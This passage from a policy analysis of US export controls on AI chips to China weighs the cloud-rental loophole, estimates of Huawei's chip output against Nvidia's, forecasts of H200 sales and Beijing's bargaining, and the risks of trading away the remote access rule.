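How much the agencies learn from cloud providers isn't public. They probably don't see everything, since in the summer of 2026 US officials were still listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips. The agencies learn less about a developer that rents from a Malaysian company than about one that rents from Oracle. Unlike an outright ban, licensing may give them more information, because applicants have to disclose customers BIS would otherwise never hear about.

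### Replies from those who favour tighter controls

McGuire makes the opposite argument about Chinese chipmaking, that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls work. Under the most generous assumptions in the analysis, Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 but produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 1.5 million chips and just under 4%. The two estimates agree partly because both rely on Huawei's published chip plans, but neither shows Huawei catching up.

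McGuire also warned that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. Split equally among four companies, that would be 750,000 each, but by November several companies had about 10,000 each in the mainland. The sales forecast was therefore far too high. The warning about the effect of such sales still holds, because the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong alone equal about two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

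McGuire thought that China's earlier refusal of H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Beijing later held back H200s too, while prices in China tripled. It could still be bargaining for Blackwell chips. But a government that accepts shortages this severe for months probably also wants to depend less on American technology, as it says. If so, licensed sales do less to keep Chinese buyers attached to Nvidia than their supporters hope.

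Tan also replies that it makes no sense to stop a company from buying a chip but let it rent the same one. In the example, the rental gap does undo more of the rule than any other gap. Tan adds that closing it would strengthen Washington's position in negotiations, because a licence to buy chips is worth more to a company that can't rent them.

This second reply also carries a risk. If the US government uses the remote access rule as a bargaining chip, as it did the Affiliates Rule, it may trade away the coverage choice that removes the most leakage in the example.
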